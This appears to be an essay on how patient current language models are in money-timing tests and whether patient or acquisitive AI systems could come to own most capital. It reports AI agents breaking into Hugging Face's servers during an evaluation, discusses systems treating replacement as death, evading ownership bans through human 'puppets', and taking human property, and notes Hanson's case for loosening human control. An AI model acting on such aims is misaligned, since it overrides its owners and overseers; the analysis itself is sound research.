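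Economists could observe selection through ownership directly only by measuring patience in the same families for several generations and tracking their wealth. Even Denmark's records of individual wealth, among the best in the world, begin only in the early 1980s.

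## How patient today's AI systems are

Several groups of researchers have tested how language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, weigh money now against money later. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only the sums and the delays. In one comparison of 16 models, 14 chose the later payment only if it offered a minimum return, which ranged from 3.8 to 7.5% a year. Other tests give very different figures, sometimes for the same family of models, and none of the tests shows what an AI system would do with wealth of its own.

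### Choosing payments for a user

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120. A model that switches to the later payment at about $105 has an implied annual interest rate of about 5%. The consistency score measures how closely a model's choices match those of someone who applies a single rate every time, with 1 being a perfect match.

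| Model | Implied yearly rate | Consistency | Rate for a one-month wait | Rate for a five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 6.8% | 5.5% |
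| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 12.6% |

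If two owners with logarithmic utility started with equal wealth, one with GPT-5 mini's discount rate and the other with Gemini 3 Pro's, the first would hold 90% of their combined wealth within 30 years. But these rates come from a question about money, which even patient people should discount at the market interest rate. American government bonds paid roughly 4% in 2025, so a model advising a perfectly patient user should still take $100 now over $102 next year. The models near the top of the table may just be applying a bond yield.

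Gemini 3 Pro's high rate for a one-month wait may come mostly from the nuisance of waiting. In one of its 20 answers, it turned down $105 in a month because the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and keeping track of it was not worth $5. Somebody with a constant rate of 9% who also wanted an extra $1.30 for the trouble of waiting, however long the wait, would have implied rates of about 24% over one month, 11% over six months, 10% over a year and 9% over five years, close to the model's 25%, 12%, 12% and 9%. Fish and colleagues suggest inconvenience of this kind as one reason many models require higher rates for short waits, though a bias towards the present would produce a similar pattern.

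The rates are fairly stable for a given model and question. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the choice of model explained 98% of the variation in rates and the name explained almost none. They leave open whether the rates would carry over to other situations. The rates also change between versions. Claude's fell from 11.4% in 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% in 4.5 Opus, while Gemini's rose from 5.4% in 2.5 Pro to 11.3% in 3 Pro. The newest models in the table date from November 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the leading models of a year later.

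### Other questions, other answers

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with a questionnaire of 27 choices that psychologists had previously given to heroin users and a comparison group. Its scoring assumes that a sum delayed by D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value, so a higher k means less patience. The comparison group had a k of about 0.013, at which a payment loses half its value when delayed by 77 days. A Claude model and a Gemini model each scored 0.0016, at which the same loss takes 625 days.

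Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that models discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. The lowest figure comes from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, which the researchers had told to play a heroin user. Without that instruction, it discounted about 5 times less steeply than people.

These models are patient only compared with the people who took the questionnaire. With a k of 0.0016, $100 now is worth as much as $158 in a year. In *EconEvals*, the Claude and Gemini models accepted between about $104 and $113 for the same wait. Part of the difference may come from applying the questionnaire's formula to a full year, since most of its questions concern shorter waits.

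The same group then raised or lowered the later sum until the model changed its choice. By this method, Qwen3-4B's average k was 0.076, about 30 times its questionnaire score and 6 times the human score. When asked to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was immediate access to the money. A larger Qwen model, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had at once.

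*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found similar disorder in open-weight models, which were offered sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. Anyone who discounts the future should want a bigger premium for a longer wait, but most of the models showed no such pattern, and Qwen3-4B accepted smaller premiums for longer waits. Only the larger Qwen3-8B clearly behaved as expected. A discount rate fitted to the other models' choices would describe a preference they don't have.

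Larger and newer models do better. In *EconEvals*, consistency tended to rise with a model's release date. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and sometimes specified a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose it every time. The version of Qwen3-4B that the group studied most closely chose it half the time, depending largely on which option was listed first.

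Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88% of the time. This is little evidence of patience, because anyone with a discount rate below about 18% should choose $100,000 in ten years. Even in capable models, some answers depended on the layout of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first.

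### Changing the answer

An owner can easily override a model's default discount rate. When Fish and colleagues stated the user's interest rate in the question, which made the task a test of arithmetic and following instructions, the models chose correctly 94 to 100% of the time.

Vaguer instructions have worked less well. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and asked them to choose between sums of about 20 cents. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini strongly shifted their choices in the instructed direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

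DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister or as an AI, and earlier ones when told they were living through a disaster. But the test measures patience very coarsely. The highest weight on a later payment that it can measure is 0.95. If the wait is four weeks, that is a discount rate of about 95% a year, so the test can't distinguish an agent with a rate of 1% from one with a rate of 50%.

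The role an AI agent is given can affect its patience more than an instruction about time. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. In 19,200 runs with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 76% of agents waited to the end. The odds of giving in at any given minute were about 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult. When the researchers removed ages and cravings from the instructions, nearly every agent waited.

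Developers may also be able to change a model's patience without giving it any instructions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the layers of Qwen3-4B that carry information about time, and added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one of them. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the pattern at a slightly higher strength made the model's writing deteriorate. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model.

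### Why these tests say little about accumulation

In the economic models of ownership, an agent gains on others by spending a smaller fraction of its wealth. None of these tests gave an AI system wealth that it could keep or spend. A system that picks $100 now for a user loses nothing, and the agents in the marshmallow test were playing for points.

Language models also learn from human writing, which contains a lot of advice about saving, so their answers may repeat what people say about patience. When the larger Qwen model played a heroin user, its answers justified waiting by citing recovery and better habits. But the real heroin users who took the questionnaire discounted delayed rewards about twice as steeply as the comparison group.

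An agent's ability to work on long tasks also does not show that it is patient. If an agent discounts rewards at 40% a year and has one day of work left on a task, the delay reduces the reward's value by only about 0.1%, so the agent still has good reason to finish. In another of Fish and colleagues' tests, agents set prices for 100 rounds, and their scores depend on profits in the last 50. Newer models tend to score higher, probably because they are better at working out how demand is changing, a skill that does not require a low discount rate.

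Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some of its actions, uses an explicit discount factor. A factor of 0.99 gives a reward 1% less weight for each step into the future, so the weight halves after 69 steps. That is about a minute if each step takes a second, or about ten weeks if each step takes a day. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that programmers mostly choose this factor for computational convenience.

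The discount factor used in training affects what a system learns to do, but the trained system doesn't necessarily discount its own aims at the same rate. Suppose developers train a system without discounting on tasks that last an hour. During training, the end of the hour matters as much as the beginning, but the system never gains anything by caring about next year. We can't tell from the discount factor whether it will come to care about next year anyway.

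### Where an AI system's discount rate would come from

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three sources: impatience itself, the risk of never collecting a reward, and a changing standard of value. For example, when a population is growing, a child born later counts for less. If an AI system controlled some capital, its impatience would depend on its training and on whom it works for.

A system that faithfully manages an owner's money applies the owner's discount rate. If a family with a rate of 5% hires such a system, it will run down the family's capital whenever r is below 5%, even if its answers to a researcher's questions imply a rate of 1%. The system might still make the family more patient in practice, because people with present bias often abandon their saving plans, and a system that kept to the plan would prevent the extra spending.

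A system with aims of its own would get them from training, whether or not its developers intended that. The tests above can't reveal the discount rate in such aims, because a model can give sensible advice about a user's $100 whatever its own aims are.

### Replacement as a risk of death

Developers replace AI systems often. Fish and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in the winter of 2024–25, but when they came to run the test with stated interest rates in January 2026, Google had already retired it. If a system expects its aims to disappear when it is shut down, the risk of replacement works like a person's risk of death. If a successor with the same aims takes over its capital, it loses nothing. In general,

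effective discount rate = ρ + (yearly rate of replacement) × (chance that its aims are lost).

The table shows this for a system with a ρ of 1% that developers replace once a year on average, at unpredictable times.

| Chance that a successor keeps both the aims and the capital | Effective discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 101% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

With logarithmic utility and a 5% interest rate, the system in the first row would have only 38% of its capital left after a year, if it was still running, while the system in the last row would have about 4% more than it started with. Raising the chance of continuity from 90% to 99% makes a difference of nine percentage points, which is larger than the gap between any two models in *EconEvals*.

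We don't know how much of a system's aims would survive when a new version replaces it. Implied interest rates changed a lot between versions of Claude and between versions of Gemini, which suggests that successors don't automatically inherit even simple tendencies. A developer could make continuity more likely by training each version on the previous one's answers, or less likely by starting from scratch.

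The risk of replacement has much less effect on the planning horizon of an AI system that works only for its owner. When a pension fund changes its manager, the fund's plans stay the same, and so would the plans of a family or company that switched to a newer model. The risk shortens a system's horizon only if the system has a goal that its replacement or its owner doesn't share.

### Subjective and calendar years

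Discount rates are yearly, but an AI system might not experience a year as people do. Suppose a system thinks 100 times as fast as a person and discounts at 1% per year of its own experience. It experiences 100 years in each calendar year, so a benefit one calendar year away counts for 1/1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its value now. This is equivalent to a continuously compounded discount rate of about 100% per calendar year.

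Interest accrues per calendar year, so a rate of 5% a year is only 0.05% per subjective year for this system, far too little to make it save. If the system and a person with a discount rate of 5% a year both had logarithmic utility and started with equal wealth, the person would hold 90% of their combined wealth after a little over two years. As with the two owners earlier, a higher interest rate wouldn't help the system catch up. To be as patient as a person who discounts at 1% a calendar year, the system would need a discount rate of 0.01% per subjective year.

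Thinking speed affects a system's patience only if the system discounts by its own clock rather than by calendar time. It might do so if it disliked waiting, but the marshmallow test, where "waiting" meant reading that another minute had passed, showed no sign of this. A system that acts for a person should discount by that person's clock. If developers release a new version every year, the risk of replacement also depends on calendar time, however fast the old version thinks. A discount factor in reinforcement learning applies per step, so a system that discounted its aims this way would have a higher discount rate per calendar year on faster hardware.

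A fast system may also be switched off most of the time. If the system in the example runs only 1% of the time, it goes through one subjective year per calendar year, so its discount rate is 1% per year in both subjective and calendar time.

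## Whether the most patient AI systems would come to own most capital

Patient owners have had centuries to acquire most capital, and they haven't done it. One explanation is that people have always been the most valuable productive resource. A patient landowner can leave a field to an heir but can't make the heir patient, and nobody can choose what the next generation of workers will care about. Whoever builds a machine, however, usually owns it and has considerable control over what it does. If AI systems did nearly all the work, owners who cared mostly about the future could invest almost everything they had in more machines that served the same aims. Owners who spent more would hold a shrinking share of capital, and heirs with different priorities would reverse this less often.

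Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Long Views Are Coming*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that competition has slowly favoured whatever can plan further ahead. Predators plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to save grain and seed for a year, and today's organisations make modest plans for a few years ahead. If competition goes on long enough, he expects actors that both care about the distant future and can plan for it to dominate. Caring about the future doesn't guarantee the ability to plan for it. An agent with a discount rate of zero could still make terrible fifty-year plans, and Hanson thinks bad planning is one of the main obstacles today.

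Trammell and Patel give the most detailed version. They predict that after full automation, wealth will go to those who start out richest, save most, invest for long-run growth, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this. At present a family that squanders its fortune can start again by earning wages, but in a fully automated economy it could not. New entrepreneurs also now take part of each year's growth away from old fortunes, which would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody owned.

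Wealth grows fastest when an investor takes neither too little risk nor too much. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet at even odds on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. Staking a tenth of its wealth each time gives typical growth of 1.5% per bet, and staking a fifth gives 2%, but staking two-fifths typically shrinks its wealth. A perfectly patient agent that stakes too much will therefore fall behind a less patient one that stakes the right amount.

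### Patience and acquisitiveness

In a 2026 conversation that Patel recorded with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell compared two equally rich people. One soon has as much as they want of whatever machines can provide. The other wants to explore the universe and never runs out of uses for capital. Trammell argued that the second person will save more and end up with most of the wealth, even if the two are equally patient.

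A patient agent has a low discount rate ρ. We can call an agent acquisitive if extra wealth stays valuable to it however much it already has, which means its utility has a low curvature γ. Suppose one AI system has a ρ of 1% and a γ of 2, another has a ρ of 10% and a γ of 1, and both live on their capital.

| Interest rate | Yearly growth of the patient system's wealth | Yearly growth of the acquisitive system's wealth |
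|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | −5% |
| 19% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 14.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 24.5% | 40% |

At an interest rate of 50%, the acquisitive system's share of their combined wealth would rise from half to 90% in 14 years, even though it is far less patient. So if automation raises returns as much as Trammell and Patel expect, the most acquisitive systems are more likely than the most patient ones to end up owning most capital.

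Imas doubts that many people are acquisitive in this sense. He argues that most people eventually have all they want, and that the industrial titans of the past accumulated wealth partly to win admiration and later spent money on building libraries. Patel replied that the titans also died, and that a few exceptions would be enough because their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. Trammell thinks such exceptions have always existed, but that their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

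AI systems need not have human appetites, so we can't infer what they would want from either view of human nature. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep running produced, acquired and traded resources without any economic instructions. But an agent can need resources without wanting an unlimited amount of them. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, imagines an agent that only wants to read Proust all day. It needs computing power to read and would mind a fine, but it has no reason to buy more computing power than it needs for reading.

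### Who would own the capital

AI agents cannot legally hold assets, as Pearson notes, and an agent that buys something today spends from its user's account. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. More recently, legislators in several American states have introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina instead proposed allowing AI agents to own and manage corporations.

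Under current law, selection through ownership acts on people who use AI. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so luck and skill no longer make fortunes diverge. Differences in saving still do, and the likely winners are patient or acquisitive people. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that selection would hardly act at all, because equal returns would freeze the distribution of wealth. This follows only if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth.

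Firms run by AI systems are a separate case. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models AI agents that work directly with one another in firms without people, and Patel expects evolution to favour whichever firms grow. But a firm can grow without changing who owns wealth. Suppose two equally large firms of this kind each earn 10% on their capital, and one pays out 1% of its capital each year while the other pays out 5%. After 50 years the first is more than seven times as large as the second. Shareholders in the second who reinvested their dividends at the same return are as rich as the first firm's shareholders. The first firm's managers control more capital, though, which matters if shareholders can't make them pay it out.

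AI systems might also own capital themselves. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if the law allows this, AI systems will end up owning all capital, because the systems instructed to seek the best returns will earn them. But a system that earns high returns for a client accumulates capital only if it keeps some of the money.

An AI system that manages people's wealth might not need to keep much of the returns to end up owning most capital. Suppose a patient person earns 5% on a fortune, spends 1% of it each year, and pays an AI manager a yearly fee of 1%. The manager spends nothing and invests its fees at 5%. After 55 years it owns as much as its client, and after about 147 years it owns 90% of their combined wealth. If many equally good managers compete and the fee falls to 0.1%, the manager takes about 225 years to own as much as its client. Competition between AI systems therefore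 delays the shift in ownership away from humans, but doesn't prevent it if the managers never spend.

A ban on AI ownership would slow this down, but there would still be ways around it. Pearson suggests that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, or keep its wealth in cryptocurrency. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also mentions AI systems that operate through human "puppets". This is risky for the system, though, because the law would treat the puppet as the owner, and the puppet could take the money.

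### Copies of a few models

Selection for patience requires agents that differ in patience, but most AI systems run on models trained by a handful of companies. *Organizing Intelligence* assumes that copies of a model share its strengths and gaps, whereas people's abilities vary. If copies also shared a discount rate and the curvature of their utility function, selection for patience could not favor one copy over another.

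Owners can give copies different instructions, but telling a copy to be patient may not lead to more saving. In the bargaining experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), researchers told each agent how heavily to discount later rounds, and they distinguish this number from the discount rate of the business the agent bargains for. A retailer can tell its agent to bargain patiently and still spend the proceeds the next day.

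As long as AI systems work for people, lasting differences in patience will come mainly from those people. For systems with aims of their own, the number of separately trained models matters more than the number of copies. If five families of models had discount rates between 4% and 8%, selection would favour the family at 4%, and patience would not increase further until somebody trained a more patient model. With thousands of modified versions in use, an extremely patient outlier is much more likely, and a single one is enough for selection to favour that level of patience.

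Copies can also share a fatal flaw, however patient they are. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give the example of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If a group of copies like that owned half the world's capital, one flaw that let thieves drain their accounts could wipe out what they had saved over centuries.

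### How long property has to last

Two owners with discount rates of 1% and 3% take about 110 years to go from equal wealth to a 90/10 split. Suppose each year carries a 1% chance of a war, revolution or new law that cancels existing claims to property. Their claims would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting 110 years, and a one-in-ten chance of lasting the 230 years that a 99/1 split requires. The acquisitive system in the table needs only 14 years at an interest rate of 50%, and its claims would have an 87% chance of lasting that long.

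Mowshowitz thinks it is unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on them to waving a note in crayon at the sea. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd to imagine that machines able to do everything would still obey human owners and the property law of 2025. Current systems don't always respect other people's property. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

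The best reply is that AI systems would need property rules too, because they would have to trade with one another and a system with savings could lose them if the rules collapsed. Some writers would let AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the law. Mowshowitz answers that AI systems could respect one another's property while taking ours, as states and mobs have often done to wealthy groups with little power.

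A single seizure would change who owned the capital at the start, but selection for saving would continue. The systems that took the capital would still differ in how much they spent, and the most frugal would gain on the others. Selection would stop only if seizures were so common that nobody could expect to keep what they had saved.

### Whether returns hold up

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects to the idea that capital will accumulate without limit. For that to happen, the return on capital after depreciation must stay above savers' discount rates no matter how much capital there already is. He puts those rates at 3 to 5%. The rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If a machine earns 30% of its price each year and loses 10% of its value, its owner makes 20%. If faster progress raises the loss to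 28%, the owner makes 2%, and most people would rather consume than save.

Imas raises a related doubt. If people have all the machine-made goods they want, the return on building more machines will fall, and the rich will consume more. Trammell points out that physical growth can overstate this return. If one robot can build a hundred by next year, but the price of a robot falls by 99% in the meantime, the owner can buy no more of other goods than before.

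Both objections weaken the forecast that workers' share of income will fall to zero. They weaken the forecast about ownership much less, since returns also fall in Becker's model. Low returns mainly affect which owners end up with most capital, because slow growth favours patient owners and fast growth favours acquisitive ones.

Land and minerals might also hold growth back. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of income at under 5%. In one of its models, output grows at the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to fixed inputs, meaning those that can't accumulate. If technology improves by 1% a year and the only fixed input is labour, which earns two-thirds of income, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace labour and the only fixed input is land, which earns 5% of income, output grows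 by 20% a year.

If land were indispensable and nothing could substitute for it, growth would eventually stop and nearly all income would go to landowners. Patient agents would then do best to buy land, as they did in Rae's 1834 account.

### Taxes, spending rules and newcomers

Trammell and Patel don't think their forecast is inevitable. They argue that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent it, and such a tax can keep ownership spread out for the reasons given earlier. But full automation would make the tax harder to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at an interest rate of 5%, but within a year at 100%. Robot factories also don't need a local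 workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters and space.

Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a common tax, and AI might help them monitor one another. But the temptation to cheat would be large, because a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and have nothing to fear from their sanctions.

Several other proposals look weaker when the owner never dies and hardly consumes. An inheritance tax collects nothing from an AI system that lives indefinitely, and a consumption tax collects little from one that reinvests everything. A minimum spending rule depends on what counts as spending. When an AI system buys more computing power to think about a problem it finds interesting, it is hard to say whether the purchase is investment or consumption. Mowshowitz adds that enforcing such a rule could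 make owners waste enormous amounts of resources.

One proposal that deals with selection directly is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the country's capital and the income from it. Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, because the scheme would otherwise stop reducing inequality. If people could sell their shares, impatient people would sell theirs to patient ones. If half of all capital were in shares that nobody could sell, and the fund behind them kept growing with the economy, the most patient owner could never get more than the other half.

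The choice of what to tax also matters. Several economists have proposed a tax on tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI use. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, the share of income from AI software eventually shrinks towards zero because computers and robots become the scarce input. A token tax would then reach only a small share of income, while a tax on the machines would reach much more. But Albrecht warns against taxing capital while firms still need workers, because less capital would then mean lower wages.

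New owners could dilute old fortunes even without taxes. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that established owners never capture all the value of new industries. If 1% of the total goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds, and Beren thinks the real percentage is much higher. Faster growth shortens the time between rounds.

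Trammell and Patel expect automation to end this turnover, and the disagreement is over who would own the new firms. If investors own the AI systems that start these firms, the value passes from some human owners to others, but if the systems own themselves, it permanently leaves human ownership.

### Aims that outlast a version

Patient agents can come to own most capital only if the same aims keep controlling the same capital. It isn't obvious what this would mean for an AI agent, which Pearson describes as a short program that keeps calling a language model. The program can switch to a different model, and one model can serve many programs with different memories. One legal proposal is to give a corporation a cryptographic key and treat whatever holds the key as its representative. A court could then determine who owned the money, but the next holder of the key could still have different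 aims.

Trammell and Patel think AI systems may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than people can, and an owner could use one as a trustee to keep heirs from spending the estate. The trustees don't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose a thousand equally rich trusts each have a 2% chance every year of passing to a version of the AI that spends everything. After a century about 130 of them remain, and these own all the capital the group has left. Selection therefore favours trusts that stick to their policy as well as save. But if all the trustees run on the same model and an update changes its aims, having many trusts gives no protection.

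Selection could also remove traits that developers deliberately gave their systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI systems make fewer copies of themselves in normal times. People can counter this by restoring helpful systems first after a failure, or by restricting the deployment of the others. If the restrictions end and nothing else rewards helpfulness, it fades over the generations. A high discount rate that developers installed to stop a system from hoarding could disappear in the same way, since any version that lost it would accumulate more capital and could pay for more copies.

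Before that happens, developers have more control, because they decide which versions to copy, and their customers mostly want systems that do useful work now. A system that hoarded its users' money would probably not stay in use long enough to accumulate much capital.

### Advantages that work faster than patience

Selection for patience may be too slow to matter. If one owner earns 30% a year and another 5%, the first becomes about 12 times as rich as the second in ten years. A two-point gap in discount rates takes 125 years to produce the same ratio.

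*If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a race in which everybody gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to earn the highest possible return. Some systems find better ideas first by luck, use the profits to enter other industries, and merge with or outspend their rivals. Because the systems can copy themselves, they don't become clumsy as they grow, and a single conglomerate may end up owning everything. Early luck determines who owns most of its shares. Patience doesn't affect the outcome because the essay assumes that everybody reinvests.

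Better information could also decide who ends up owning most capital. Beren compares human investors with the European aristocracy, who owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost their dominance. Their wealth was in land, while the growth was in factories and railways, which outsiders understood better. Human investors could try to avoid this by owning a small piece of everything, but Beren doubts that they can buy into new industries early enough. Trammell is more hopeful, because private companies account for well under a fifth of the value of sizeable American firms.

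These advantages will probably shrink with time, because competitors copy good ideas and, as Pearson puts it, "an edge every agent has is not an edge". Differences in saving can continue after returns have evened out, so the more patient owners' share of capital would then start to grow from whatever level the earlier competition had left it at. The patient owner left with the least capital might need centuries to catch up.

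Competition for income from AI could also make everyone save more, patient or not. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all labour on an unknown future date, and each household's share of the income from AI labour depends on how much capital it owns that day. Every household saves more to get a larger share. But the households are all alike, so they all give up consumption and none gets a larger share.

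When shares of AI labour are proportional to wealth, Maresca finds that one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. The return on machines falls at the same time because people build so many. Lenders demand the high rate because a loan, unlike a machine, gives them no claim to AI labour.

If households did differ in patience, the way AI labour is divided could magnify a small lead. After 20 years, the patient owner with a discount rate of 1% is about 1.5 times as rich as the impatient one. If AI labour were divided in proportion to wealth, the patient owner would also get 1.5 times as much of it. In the most unequal case that Maresca considers, the patient owner would get about five times as much. Patience alone would take another 60 years to produce a ratio that large.

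### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems respect human property but keep their own earnings. People and AI systems then both accumulate capital, and the AI-owned share rises towards 100%. Inequality among people may fall after an early rise, because they all live in a small, slow-growing part of the economy.

Their framework leaves preferences out by design, so this outcome needs a further assumption about saving. Suppose people start with 99% of the capital and AI systems with 1%, everyone earns the same return, and nobody has any other income. If people spend 3% of their wealth each year and the AI systems spend nothing, the AI systems own half of all capital after about 150 years. If people also spend nothing, they keep their 99% even though their labour is worthless, so in this example their share falls only because they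 want to consume. If AI systems also earned income from their work, their share would grow faster.

Trade between the two economies can also shift wealth. In a model from *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), two people and an AI agent each sell services. The AI agent offers by far the best service but always buys from itself, so money that people spend on it never comes back to them. In one equilibrium, the two people therefore buy only from each other, even though each purchase gives them less.

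People can grow richer even as their share of capital falls. If human wealth grows by 10% a year and AI-owned wealth by 20%, both compounded continuously, then after 50 years people who began with 99% of the capital have about 40% of it, but are nearly 150 times as rich as before. After a century they have less than 0.5%. Their ability to live well then depends on whether they can afford land and energy that far richer buyers also want, and whether the AI systems still leave their property alone.

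### What the winner would want

An agent that comes to own most capital by saving eventually has to decide what the savings are for. Trammell mentions political, philosophical or religious influence, which can turn into an arms race because each side wants to outspend the other. A utilitarian might want to create enormous numbers of happy beings. Patel's example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to another star system, builds copies of itself from the material there, and sends them on. It would keep investing as long as there were places left to go.

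The tastes of the system that came to own most capital would also determine what everyone else could earn. People could make a living by providing dancing and conversation if it enjoyed them, but if it only wanted more machines, almost nobody with money would want to hire a person.

Hanson thinks it would be very good for long-sighted actors to arrive. He argues that people neglect the future and tolerate avoidable risks of extinction because most of the harm would come later. He would even consider freeing some organisations from tight human control so that competition could select the ones with the longest views. He admits that he is wary of powerful organisations whose preferences differ from ours, but he fears that always deferring to short-sighted humans would mean neglecting the future forever.

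However, equally patient agents can want very different things. An owner who wants to preserve the rainforest and one who wants to cover the Earth in solar panels can both have a discount rate of zero. Each would work hard to prevent a catastrophe that threatened its plans, but human extinction might not threaten them. Wanting more money doesn't show what an agent wants it for either, since a charity that can always help one more person has as much use for extra money as a miser.

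People also disagree about whether it would be bad for AI systems to own most capital. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful and gradual transfer is much less troubling if we regard AI agents as deserving to inherit the future, as our children do. Whether they deserve to depends on what they are like, and the process that made them rich selected them for spending little.

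It would be hard to find out in time what the most patient AI systems want. While they are accumulating capital, a system that wants rainforests and one that wants solar panels may buy the same data centres and power stations, because both want the highest return. An observer could tell how patient they are from how little they spend, but might not learn what they want until they own enough to start building it.
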